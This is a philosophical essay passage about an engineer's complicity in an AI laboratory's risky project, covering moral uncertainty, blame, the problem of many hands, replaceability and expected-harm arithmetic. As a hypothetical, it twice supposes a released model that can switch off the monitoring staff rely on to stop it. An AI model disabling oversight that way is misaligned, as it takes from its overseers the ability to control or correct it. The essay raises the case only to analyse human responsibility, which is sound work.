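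If her 30% confidence comes from reading Shiller, it applies to a replacement that people accept. The danger at her laboratory is a replacement against people's will, which she might be 95% confident would be wrong. The threshold would then rise to 95 ÷ 0.05, or 1,900.

The 1% chance of disaster doesn't change the threshold, because it reduces the possible gain and loss by the same factor, but it makes the project's other benefits more important by comparison. If Lena scores a good replacement at only 100, the expected value of the risk from the whole project is 0.01 × (0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 100), or −0.9. If a wrongful replacement would kill everyone and its badness were proportional to the number of deaths, −0.9 would correspond to 72 million lives. A laboratory could perhaps claim that its models will do enough good in medicine over several decades to offset that, but Lena's salary won't.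 And an opponent who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice some people's lives to benefit others won't accept any such offsetting.

Critics of the method ask what it means to say that 233 on one moral view outweighs 100 on another. A utilitarian measures well-being, but someone who believes that people have a right not to be replaced may have no unit to measure in and believe only that some acts are forbidden. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by ten doesn't change how utilitarianism ranks options or gambles, but it can reverse Lena's result.

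She could set a common scale by finding a case on which both views agree, for instance that one painless killing with no further effects is equally bad on each. But a utilitarian may expect trillions of happy artificial lives, which would make *x* enormous on this scale. Even if Lena were 99% sure that replacement is wrong, a score above 9,900 on the other side would outweigh that, and trillions of lives against eight billion would exceed that score. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because an improbable view determines the result if the value at stake is large enough. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, raises a doubt about the number itself. He objects that a dystopia may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia, which suggests that such sums are a poor measure of how much a future matters.

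MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest adjusting the scores of views that share no scale so that both have the same variance across the options. With only two options, helping and refusing, the scores then differ by the same amount on both views, so the view in which Lena has more confidence wins. Acting on the view she finds most probable would have the same result. Under both methods, she should refuse if she is 70% confident in the view against helping, and also if she is only 51% confident, which seems a thin margin for a decision about everyone's future.

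The figures don't account for the fact that people who wait can change their minds, which ought to matter to both sides. If Shiller is right, humanity can still replace itself in 200 years, after learning whether AI systems are conscious and asking people what they want. A successionist would count the delay as a loss, but a small one compared with a civilisation that might last for millions of years. But if Shiller is wrong and humanity has already gone, nobody can undo the mistake. An undecided engineer therefore has a strong reason not to help bring about replacement now, even if she can't compare how much is at stake under different moral theories.

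### Whether sincere moral error excuses

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Elizabeth Harman argues that what a person ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how confident the person is in each. On her account, being wrong about morality, even completely, usually does not excuse a person who acts wrongly.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman think that not knowing an act is wrong often excuses the person who does it. People generally accept that ignorance of facts can excuse. A host who puts arsenic in a guest's tea isn't to blame for the death if he had every reason to think it was sugar. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen extends this to ignorance of right and wrong. His example is a Hittite lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody questions the practice. What the lord does is terrible, but Rosen thinks he isn't to blame, because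 he has no idea that it is wrong and it would have taken a moral genius to find out.

Zimmerman and Rosen argue that a person who acts wrongly because of a false moral belief is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the belief. He is to blame for the belief only if he acquired or kept it by managing his thinking badly, for example by refusing to listen to critics. But he is to blame for refusing to listen only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't refuse. If he didn't know, the same question arises about that ignorance. So he is to blame only if his ignorance can be traced back to something he did knowing that he shouldn't. Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), concludes that people are to blame much less often than we suppose. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that a particular person is to blame, since we know so little about how he came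 to think as he does.

Harman argues that a belief can be blameworthy even if the person isn't to blame for how they came to hold it. She imagines Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. We blame Max even if he has never avoided an argument against his views. She thinks we do so because his belief itself shows that he doesn't care enough about what makes killing wrong.

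Lena's chief looks more like Max than like the Hittite lord. He knows that billions of people don't want to lose control of their future, and his mistake, if it is one, is to think that this doesn't count for much. People around him also say publicly that he is wrong. A chief who met only people like those who loudly applauded Faggella's talk might think his opinion normal, but he would have to be remarkably isolated never to hear another. Even Rosen could blame him if he had deliberately avoided hearing objections. It is harder to blame a hypothetical successionist who agonises over Shiller's argument for years and gives up money to keep the project voluntary, but makes a mistake in population ethics, because the way she treats people doesn't show a lack of proper concern for them.

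Even if the chief had a good excuse, it would not excuse Lena, because he could be blameless and still be doing wrong. Suppose a father sincerely believes he is entitled to take his son from the boy's mother, and a friend who knows he is not drives the car. The father's sincerity does not excuse the friend, even if it excuses the father.

On Rosen's view, Lena may even be more open to blame than her chief, because she suspects that the project is wrong. If she comes to believe that she ought, all things considered, to stop, and goes to work anyway, she meets Rosen's condition for blame. If she concludes instead that her salary outweighs the moral objection, Rosen might excuse her for misjudging how much morality matters, but Harman certainly would not.

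### When the principal's view is reasonable

Helping the chief can be complicity even if intelligent people disagree about replacement after careful thought. Such disagreement is a good reason to let him argue his case and perhaps to blame him less, but it gives him no authority to act on his view at the expense of people who reject it. Similarly, a doctor may reasonably believe that a blood transfusion is best for a patient, and may be medically correct, but she must not give it to a competent adult who has refused it. A nurse who knows about the refusal and helps her give the transfusion is complicit.

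Reasonable disagreement strengthens the case against the chief. If the value of replacement were as obvious as the value of clean water, he might have some excuse for not consulting people. The more evenly balanced the arguments are, the less entitled he is to decide for everyone by exposing them to the risk of an irreversible outcome.

The case would be different if the chief worked only on a replacement that people could freely accept or reject, with effective safeguards against any other kind. Suppose Lena still thought this wrong because she values humanity in the way Cohen might. She could be complicit only if her view were correct, and she couldn't be sure that it was. She would have grounds to refuse the work herself, but weak grounds for accusing a colleague who stayed. At her actual laboratory, the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it, so Lena has a principal wrong to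 answer for even if she leaves the value of an AI civilisation undecided.

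## Dividing responsibility inside a large organisation

If Lena's laboratory wrongs people by exposing them to danger, the chief and his 2,000 technical staff all play some part in it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. He called this the *problem of many hands*, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but no single member seems to be.

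### Blaming the top, or everybody

Thompson thinks that putting all the responsibility on the leader, the obvious person to blame, distorts what responsibility means. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the article, gives his reasons. Leaders have imperfect control over their subordinates, and real decisions often don't follow the official chain of authority. A leader who announces that he takes full responsibility may also cut the inquiry short, with little consequence for himself.

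The alternative is to blame the laboratory as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that some philosophers treat a group as a moral agent distinct from its members, while others deny that a group can be one. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, leaves that dispute open. A court can fine a company without settling it, and people inside the company will bear the cost either way. Thompson objects to blaming *only* the organisation, because that either makes every member equally guilty or excuses them all. An engineer who fought against a release would be judged the same as its keenest supporter.

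Thompson holds that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions helped to cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He leaves little room for excuses under either condition. He rejects the plea that somebody else would have done the work, and he doubts most officials who say they had no choice. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, still makes a choice. A laboratory with a rival close behind is in much the same position, since it can often release later or spend more on safety.

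Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described narrowly. Hardly anyone could be responsible for "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, but people can be responsible for skipping particular precautions. Similarly, Lena's colleagues may be able to say who shortened the tests even if they can't say who is responsible for the danger to humanity. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one person can be more responsible than another without each owing a proportionate share of compensation. Assigning responsibility therefore doesn't require dividing 80 million expected deaths by 2,000.

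Thompson admits that this method has a limit. Even after an investigator has found every fault and blamed everyone who deserves it, the disaster may be far greater than all those faults put together.

### Five senses of responsibility

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly, according to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. It occurs when a group can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. A better investigation might solve Thompson's problem, but under this definition it wouldn't find a responsible individual.

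They distinguish five senses of responsibility, and each has its own version of the problem. Someone has an *obligation* if she ought to make sure something happens. She has the *virtue* of responsibility if she takes on such obligations voluntarily and with judgement. These two senses concern the future. *Accountability*, roughly having to explain what happened, concerns the past, as do blameworthiness and liability.

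Suppose that Lena's laboratory releases a model that can switch off the monitoring its staff rely on to stop it. Three teams had a part in this. Lena's training team made the model much more capable in the final month. The testing team had tested it before then. The release team offered it to the public on the strength of the test report. Everyone followed the laboratory's procedures, which said nothing about improvements made after testing. (Set aside for now the chief's general willingness to run risks, and look only at this mishap.)

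Nobody at the company had the job of checking that the tests covered the final model. If no individual had reason to notice this gap, no individual is blameworthy, although it is fair to expect a company of this size to test what it sells. Responsibility is therefore missing in the sense of blame. It is also missing in the sense of obligation, but the chief could fix that in an afternoon by giving somebody the job. The chief is still accountable, as the person who approves every release and has to explain this one. A tester with the virtue of responsibility might have asked, without being told to, what had changed since her report. The company might be liable for damages even if the law required nothing of its employees.

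The reverse can also happen. Suppose Lena knew the tests were out of date and kept quiet, and a temporary committee approved the release and then dissolved. Lena is now to blame, but nobody has to give an account of the decision.

Even if somebody should have had an obligation, we still have to decide who. One suggestion in the book is to give a task to the person best placed to do it. The reviewer objects that this person may have something more valuable to do. Lena probably knows better than anyone which of her changes make old tests worthless, but the laboratory might still do better to have her list those changes and let a tester act on the list.

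### Voids and fragments

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish two problems. In a *responsibility void*, nobody is responsible for some feature of an outcome. When responsibility is *fragmented*, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

They hold a person responsible for a feature if she can act on her own judgement, her action was one of its causes, and she could have done something less likely to contribute to it. An action counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By this test, an action can be a cause without having changed the result, as with the bombers over Dresden.

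Their example of a void is two friends who have arranged to meet but forgotten to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends go to different ones. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because going to the other place would have been just as likely to fail. The example is convincing only if we ignore that the friends could have agreed on a place beforehand, and they may well be responsible for forgetting to. When one decision leaves a void, there is often reason to look at an earlier decision.

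Responsibility at the laboratory is fragmented. Lena's team is responsible for how capable the model is, the testing team for testing an old version, and the release team for offering the model to the public. The danger came from the combination of these actions, and whether anyone is responsible for the combination depends on what the teams believed. If a team thought there was even a small chance that the others had slipped up, it could have made the combination less likely by holding back its own contribution, so it is responsible for the combination as well as for its own part. If each team was certain, with good reason, that the others had done their work properly, it had no reason to think its own actions could lead to the combination. In that case there is a responsibility void, because nobody is responsible for the combination.

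Braham and van Hees think such voids need rather peculiar conditions, at least in committees, though they are less confident about other settings. Certainty is a demanding condition. An engineer who has seen a colleague skip a test to meet a deadline does not satisfy it, and most engineers have probably seen that happen.

They also prove that any procedure without a dictator will, for some combination of choices and beliefs, produce either a void or fragmented responsibility. A dictator here is somebody who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. One of their examples fits a release decision in which any of three teams can cancel the release, any of them can delay it if none cancels, and it goes ahead only if all three approve. If each team approves, expecting the others to approve as well, all three are responsible for every feature of the result, including that nobody cancelled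 or delayed the release. But the same rule fragments responsibility when the teams choose differently.

The theorem shows that voids or fragments are possible under every such procedure, but not that they are common. It also covers features nobody cares about, such as whether a job candidate is bald. Braham and van Hees conclude that we should prevent voids and put up with fragmentation. That seems the right choice for a laboratory too. But to compare the teams, somebody has to decide whether it is worse to test the wrong version or to release it to the public, and anyone who wants to escape blame can dispute the answer.

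### Software, and models built from other models

Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of computing, applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument and extends it to machine learning. She originally described four levels at which software involves many hands. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program, and some parts come from outside the company. The program also depends on other programs and on hardware that may itself be at fault.

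Machine learning adds more people at every stage. Some choose the data and decide what the model should learn to do, others choose the type of model, and others train many versions and pick the one that scores best. Another group monitors the model once customers are using it. A bias in the data can grow at each later stage. Many developers also start with a model that a large company has already trained, such as BERT, and adapt it to a purpose its makers never considered. Many people worked on that original model too. If Lena's method goes into a model that other companies adapt, she will never meet most of the people whose work combines with hers.

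Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because some errors are part of how statistical models work. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. They can fairly say they expected some mistakes. If the system does much worse in use, they may give the same explanation even when the real cause is their own carelessness.

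Even so, they regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that developers can solve. That is plausible for a laboratory that records every change to its code and data. Such records would show that Lena changed the model after the tests, but not who should have noticed.

### Whether engineers may plead many hands

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks that engineers commit a fallacy when they disclaim responsibility because many people contributed. They assume that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible, but people can also *take* responsibility, alone or by agreement. He accuses Nissenbaum of confusing many hands with many causes. Even if a failure has a hundred causes, an engineer can take responsibility for one of them. Professional codes already include such commitments. Members of the IEEE, an engineers' association, undertake to acknowledge and correct errors.

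Davis mentions the joke about an engineer who is waiting to be executed on a faulty guillotine and announces that he can see the problem. On Davis's reading, the engineer takes on responsibility for fixing it by saying so, and would have had none if he had kept quiet.

This argument answers engineers who say that nothing can be done. Nobody had created an obligation to compare the tests with the final model, and Lena could have created one by offering to do the job herself. The argument is less useful for assigning blame, because a person does not become guilty of a fault by volunteering to repair it, or innocent by staying silent. If responsibility came only from volunteering, engineers could avoid it by never volunteering. Davis avoids this result by allowing that people have some responsibilities they did not choose, such as a driver's responsibility to stop and see to a cat he has run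 over through no fault of his own.

The joke also shows that an engineer can take responsibility for the wrong thing. The condemned man feels responsible for whether the guillotine works. Lena could likewise make the danger worse by taking full responsibility for the quality of her training methods and promptly correcting every error. Davis's argument gives her a way to accept responsibility, but she still has to ask what the laboratory is using her work for.

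### Giving somebody the job

Thompson later proposed designing responsibility into organisations. People who know about a defective structure and have the power to change it may be responsible for the harm that follows, even when it is large in scale. But the designers of an old procedure may have left, and those who knew of its faults may have lacked the power to fix them. He would therefore assign particular people in advance to watch for such defects and to correct them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame. He concedes that, ironically, this increases the number of people involved.

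These overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are difficult to combine. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill had to promote the industry as well as keep it safe, and some of its officials hoped to work for the companies they regulated. The government later split the agency into three. Before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their highest ratings to bad mortgage securities, and the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings. Overseers at Lena's laboratory would face the same pressures if the chief could dismiss them, or if their bonuses rose with sales. Outsiders would be freer to object, but they would depend on people like Lena to tell them what had changed.

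### Signs that nobody will be responsible

An engineer can often tell in advance that her organisation is producing the problem, for example when the people who could recognise a danger each have only part of the information. Thompson criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for saying that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it. Lena can check whether anyone at the laboratory receives both the test results and the list of later changes. If she finds no one, her three teams could repeat their mistake with the next model.

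It is also a bad sign if staff can't name the person who decides. When the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Lena could ask who has the authority to stop a training run at three in the morning. If she gets two names, or the name of a department, the laboratory has not settled who decides.

Approval by committee is harder to judge, because a committee can combine information that no member has alone, but it can also approve something that all its members oppose. Braham and van Hees take this second possibility from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Suppose a company may release a model only if it is safe, secure and useful, and three managers vote separately on each point. The first doubts that it is safe, the second that it is secure and the third that it is useful. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model,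 although all three managers think it should not. Pettit concludes that none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each manager could have stopped the release by voting differently. A simpler remedy is to have the managers vote on the release itself and to record their names.

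## Contributions that seem too small or too replaceable to matter

Even if a laboratory records who did what, an engineer can admit her part and deny that it matters. Lena might say that her improvement to training is too slight for anyone to notice, that the laboratory would have built a dangerous model without it, or that someone else would do her job if she left. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He begins with a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them, because another scientist would otherwise do it. Glover thinks this reasoning is very hard to refute if the rightness of an act depends mainly on its consequences, though most people distrust it because a hired killer could say the same.

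### Harm too small to notice

Sometimes a contribution looks small only because the problem is so large. A child saved from a famine matters as much as she would if nobody else were hungry, even if the gift that saved her seems like nothing beside the famine. The excuse that a contribution is too small to matter is harder to answer when the harm it does really is tiny.

Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. The next week, troubled by moral doubts, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, though the village goes as hungry as before. Glover answers with a *principle of divisibility*, which holds that where harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm it helps to produce.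 If 100 such acts make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of the harm.

The principle doesn't cover all-or-nothing results, such as winning an election. If a candidate needs 1,000 votes to win, the 1,300th vote doesn't affect the result, whereas each heater left on during a power shortage might prolong everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. But the size of a party's vote can also affect how many people support it next time, and Glover does apply the principle to each vote's contribution to that effect.

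Glover's essay inspired part of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), including the case of the harmless torturers. In the version Nefsky uses in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one. The victim can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he ends in agony. Parfit thought people who excuse the torturers make mistakes in "moral mathematics". The headings in Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021) name mistakes of this kind, including ignoring small chances, ignoring small or imperceptible effects, and crediting each person with a share of the total.

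Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference* that the torturers' case is impossible as described. Suppose someone asks the victim after each turn whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end. If no turn changed how he felt, he would still say no at the highest setting. So at least one turn must make a difference he can feel, and every torturer risks making that turn.

Nefsky challenges the claim that all such cases contain a threshold. There may be no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, and perhaps no exact setting at which discomfort becomes pain. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* allows that there may be no fact about whether a single contribution has any causal role. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in a blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), that these cases are always misdescribed. In his view,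 either many acts each make a very small difference or a few acts trigger a large one, and the expected harm is much the same.

Lena can leave this dispute open if the danger is extinction, because death is not an imperceptible harm. Her work slightly raises each living person's chance of suffering the whole harm. The beans are a closer comparison if people lose control of their future one decision at a time. Each step might then be too small to notice, and the principle of divisibility would apply.

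### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose that all 2,000 of the laboratory's technical staff worked on the model, and that any 1,500 of them could have built it. Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the result would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Without Lena, the other 1,999 would still have built the model, so by this test she did not cause it. But the same is true of each of her colleagues, so the test implies that none of the people who built the model caused it.

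Braham and van Hees's test for causes avoids this result. It is essentially the test that the legal scholar Richard Wright had proposed, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. The work of Lena and any 1,499 of her colleagues was enough to produce the model, but without Lena that group would have been one person short. She is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause. The same reasoning applies to everyone else on the staff.

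The set may include only things that actually happened. The engineer who would have taken Lena's job never did her work, so his availability doesn't stop her from being a cause. By the same reasoning, the canteen cook is a cause if the staff ate his lunches and couldn't have worked without eating, even though they could have bought sandwiches instead.

That may seem to make causes too easy to find. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, similarly complains that American courts might treat someone's conduct as a cause even though it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the injury. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation from legal responsibility and from liability, so the cook can be a cause without owing anyone anything. The test is an answer to Lena if she says she caused nothing,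 but it doesn't show what would change if she refused to do the work.

A researcher needs to estimate the expected effect of her contribution. Kagan explains this with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer makes a difference only if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25. If the butcher sells 67, no single purchase makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. But a customer who has no idea how many chickens will sell has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25, so the expected effect of her purchase is the suffering of one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if the butcher orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales, the expected effect is (1/*T*) × *T* = 1.

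Kagan grants that the argument fails for a customer who knows that sales will come to 67. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks people often know this kind of thing. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this sales history knows that sales are almost certainly nowhere near that threshold. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, although Kagan's reasoning would put it at about one extra shirt printed. Budolfson says real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that passes its sell-by date, and that even small buffers matter if they are reliable.

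In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffer. If that is more people than could ever be expected to change, acting together would be as pointless as acting alone, and morality would require the same of the group as of its members. He thinks the strongest arguments that an individual needn't bother apply equally to the group.

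Lena's laboratory may have buffers too. If it has fixed a release date to suit a conference, finishing training two days early might change nothing. But a laboratory that is short of chips will probably use whatever she saves to train the model for longer, so hardly anything absorbs her contribution. She can get some idea of which is true by asking what the laboratory did with the last saving she made.

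### Lena's expected harm, worked three ways

The following calculations assume that the project has a 1% chance of leading to replacement, that replacement would kill everyone, and that 8.3 billion people are alive (slightly more than the round figure used earlier). They ignore any good the models might do.

An *equal share* divides the expected deaths by the number of technical staff:

0.01 × 8.3 billion ÷ 2,000 = 41,500.

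This assumes that the staff's work accounts for the whole risk, with none due to the chief's decisions or the chip makers, and that everyone on the staff adds the same amount. It is an average, and averages can mislead. In Kagan's example, five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, the fifth could justify joining the group instead of saving a stranger whom nobody else will help, even though joining saves no one. 41,500 is the difference Lena should expect to make only if nothing she knows about her work sets it apart from the average.

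An adjustment for *replaceability* compares Lena's taking the job with her refusing it. If she is 90% replaceable, only a tenth of her share depends on her:

0.1 × 41,500 = 4,150.

The result is the same whether the 90% means that the laboratory has a 90% chance of finding someone just as good or that it will certainly find someone who achieves 90% as much. But the calculation still starts from the equal share, so it is no better than the first at measuring what Lena adds.

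The *speed* calculation doesn't use shares at all. It assumes that Lena's work brings the project forward by a week, even compared with a laboratory that has hired her replacement, and that a week's delay would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, from 1% to 0.99%:

0.0001 × 8.3 billion = 830,000.

This is 200 times the previous answer. A delay could lower the risk if testers used the time to find faults, but not if the laboratory spent it improving the product's appearance. It might even raise the risk if it let a more careless rival overtake the laboratory. Nobody has measured the 0.01 points, and if the true figure were a tenth of that, the answer would fall to 83,000.

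The equal share and the speed calculation are closer than they look. If each week's delay removed 0.01 points, 100 weeks would remove the whole 1%. Dividing those 100 weeks equally among 2,000 people gives each a twentieth of a week, or just over eight hours. A twentieth of the speed calculation's 830,000 is 41,500, which is the equal share. So the speed calculation treats Lena as worth 20 average colleagues, which is possible if every team uses her methods. It is less plausible that everyone on the staff brings the project forward by a week, because that would add up to 38 years, unless their contributions overlap. If a training run needs both Lena's code and a colleague's data, the absence of either might cause the same week's delay.

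The speed calculation has the right form for deciding whether to stay because, unlike the equal share, it compares the world with Lena in the job to the world without her. But it also relies on the least certain number, so Lena would do better to find out what a delay would be used for than to work out her share more precisely.

### Whether someone else would do the job

The 90% was an assumption, and Lena might be tempted to choose a high figure. Replaceability is a popular excuse, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI models, has used it about his own work. For a junior post with hundreds of good applicants, 90% may be too low. But a specialist with few equals is harder to replace, and the laboratory may have to hire from a rival or a university. That leaves a vacancy there, which another specialist may fill, and so on until a post stays empty or someone enters the field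 who otherwise wouldn't have. If the danger comes from the whole industry, Lena should consider the industry's loss, which could be much smaller or much larger than her own laboratory's.

The effect of one researcher leaving also depends on what limits the laboratory's progress. Budolfson describes ranchers who lease public land and graze as many cattle as their permits allow, so a small change in the price of beef doesn't affect the size of their herds. Similarly, a laboratory that is short of chips rather than engineers might train as large a model as its chips allow, no matter who leaves. But Lena specialises in getting more out of the same chips, so this gives her little reason to think her work makes no difference.

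Her replacement might also be less careful. Suppose he would work as fast as she does but raise the project's risk by 0.001 percentage points through carelessness. Her departure would then add 83,000 expected deaths, 20 times the 4,150 it would prevent according to the replaceability calculation. A tiny difference in care could reverse the answer. Bernard Williams's George, a chemist offered a weapons job that a keener man would otherwise take, faces a choice of this kind. But Lena has much less scope for care than a tester does, because a method that makes training cheaper is about as dangerous whoever writes it. Most of her colleagues probably also think they are more careful than whoever would replace them.

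Glover points out effects that the calculations miss. If Lena refuses the work because she cares about its consequences, she will probably look for something more useful to do. If she takes the job, the applicant who is turned down may care less about the consequences and might not do the same. Her refusal on principle may also make such work less respectable among her colleagues, which a rejected applicant's complaints about the job market would not do. If she takes the job intending to work as slowly as she can without being dismissed, she has to deceive people every day and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

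These effects don't always defeat the excuse. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and hardly any chance of other work. If the side effects really do favour taking the job, Glover thinks we should accept that it makes no difference. (He adds that such conclusions should sometimes remain unpublished, and says he has hidden this one at the end of his essay.)

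When a scientist argues that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job, people often reply, "What if everyone said that?" Glover draws on an argument by David Lyons to argue that this doesn't refute the scientist. The fair version of the question is what would happen if every scientist in that position took the job. Each acceptance makes no difference, so the answer is the same for all of them as for one.

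Each person in a laboratory can be replaceable even when the whole staff is not. Suppose the laboratory employs 2,000 people and 200 equally good outsiders are willing to work there. Any one employee can be replaced, but if more than 200 leave, some positions will stay unfilled. If all 2,000 use their replaceability as an excuse to stay, the excuse remains true of each of them, partly because so many people are willing to do the work. But if they would all prefer the project to slow down, they have together prevented the outcome they wanted.

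The 200 outsiders are a buffer in Budolfson's sense, so Lena's resignation alone might achieve very little. She could promise to leave if 300 colleagues did the same, since that many departures would exceed the buffer. Her departure could also shrink the buffer by discouraging some of the outsiders. Glover calls this kind of effect a *spiral*, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Spirals can turn a small act into a large effect, but usually no one can predict where one will begin, and most resignations probably don't start one.

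### What the calculations leave out

The calculations matter less to someone who thinks taking part in a wrong is objectionable in itself. Kutz holds the Dresden bomber crews accountable however little difference each of them made, and on his view it doesn't matter whether Lena's figure is 4,150 or 830,000.

Parfit had tried to reach a similar result by looking at consequences. In *Reasons and Persons* he held that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. But Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference to the harm should belong to the set. Parfit later withdrew the idea. He had said others were mistaken to ignore the effects of what we together do, but in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine", because we never need to appeal to such effects.

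Nefsky also doubts that accountability of Kutz's kind gives anyone a reason to act differently. She discusses his example of two friends having a picnic, one of whom spreads the blanket over a gardener's flowers while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, but she did nothing wrong. Similarly, if a torturer's turn of the dial plays no part in causing the pain, it is hard to see why being accountable for the pain would make his turn wrong. He may want to avoid being accountable, but that is a concern about himself, not the victim.

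Nefsky's own solution, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that someone can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. She takes an example from Parfit in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel. Nefsky thinks a person who pours in a pint can still help, as long as her contribution isn't superfluous. It would be superfluous if the cart were already full, but not if too few people might contribute. Lena could likewise help to cause a disaster even if her leaving wouldn't make it any less likely. But it is hard to say why she should care about helping in this sense if nobody would be better off without her help. Fanciullo takes up this question in *What Is the Point of Helping*.

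Glover is suspicious of anyone who refuses to take part when her refusal makes things worse. He discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that a lie may come to rule the world, but not through me. Someone who follows it may avoid doing wrong herself while other people suffer for it. Glover suggests that we hesitate to reject the principle because we confuse judging acts with judging people. If Lena's replacement really would be more dangerous, we could admire Lena for refusing to build the model and still think she should have stayed.

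## What contributors know and what they avoid knowing

On Lepora and Goodin's account, even if Lena's contribution matters, she has a case to answer only if she knew, or could and should have known, what it might serve. This makes ignorance a tempting defence, and people can to some extent choose to stay ignorant.

### Four states of mind

Suppose the testing team finds that the newest model, which Lena's methods helped train, can switch off the monitoring that staff rely on to stop it. The team posts its report on an internal page. If Lena reads the report and goes on improving the model, she acts with *knowledge*. If she hasn't read it but has noticed strange gaps in the monitoring records and carries on without checking, she is *reckless*, because she consciously takes an unjustified risk. If the possibility never crosses her mind, though a careful engineer would have thought of it, she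 is *negligent*. *Willful blindness* means deliberately avoiding facts that one suspects would show one's work to be wrong, as Lena does if she is fairly sure what the report contains and leaves it unopened so that she can say she never saw it.

All four concern facts. Rosen and Harman disagree about a separate case, in which someone knows the facts but doesn't realise that the act is wrong.

The leading American statement on willful blindness is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, copied a French company's deep fryer for an American customer. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no American patent marking, and then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him it had copied the fryer. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability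 that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Someone who meets both conditions counts as knowing the fact. Indifference to a known risk isn't enough. The decision was 8–1, according to the law firm Jones Day's note on the case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011).

The first condition fits Lena's main worry badly. She puts the chance of replacement at 1%, which nobody would call a high probability, so she could avoid every fact about it and still pass the Court's test. A strict test makes sense when a court is deciding whether to hold someone liable. But an engineer deciding what to read should look sooner when more is at stake. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 5% chance that the report describes a fault adding 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a 1 in 50 chance that she could get it corrected. Reading the report is then worth

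0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8,300 expected lives,

which is a lot for an hour's work, even if she has overestimated each number several times over.

Whether her 1% estimate means she knows about a wrong also depends on which wrong it is. She doesn't know that the project will end in replacement, so at worst she is reckless about that. But the wrong her laboratory is assumed to commit is exposing people to danger, and she does know about that, since a 1% chance of everyone's death is a danger.

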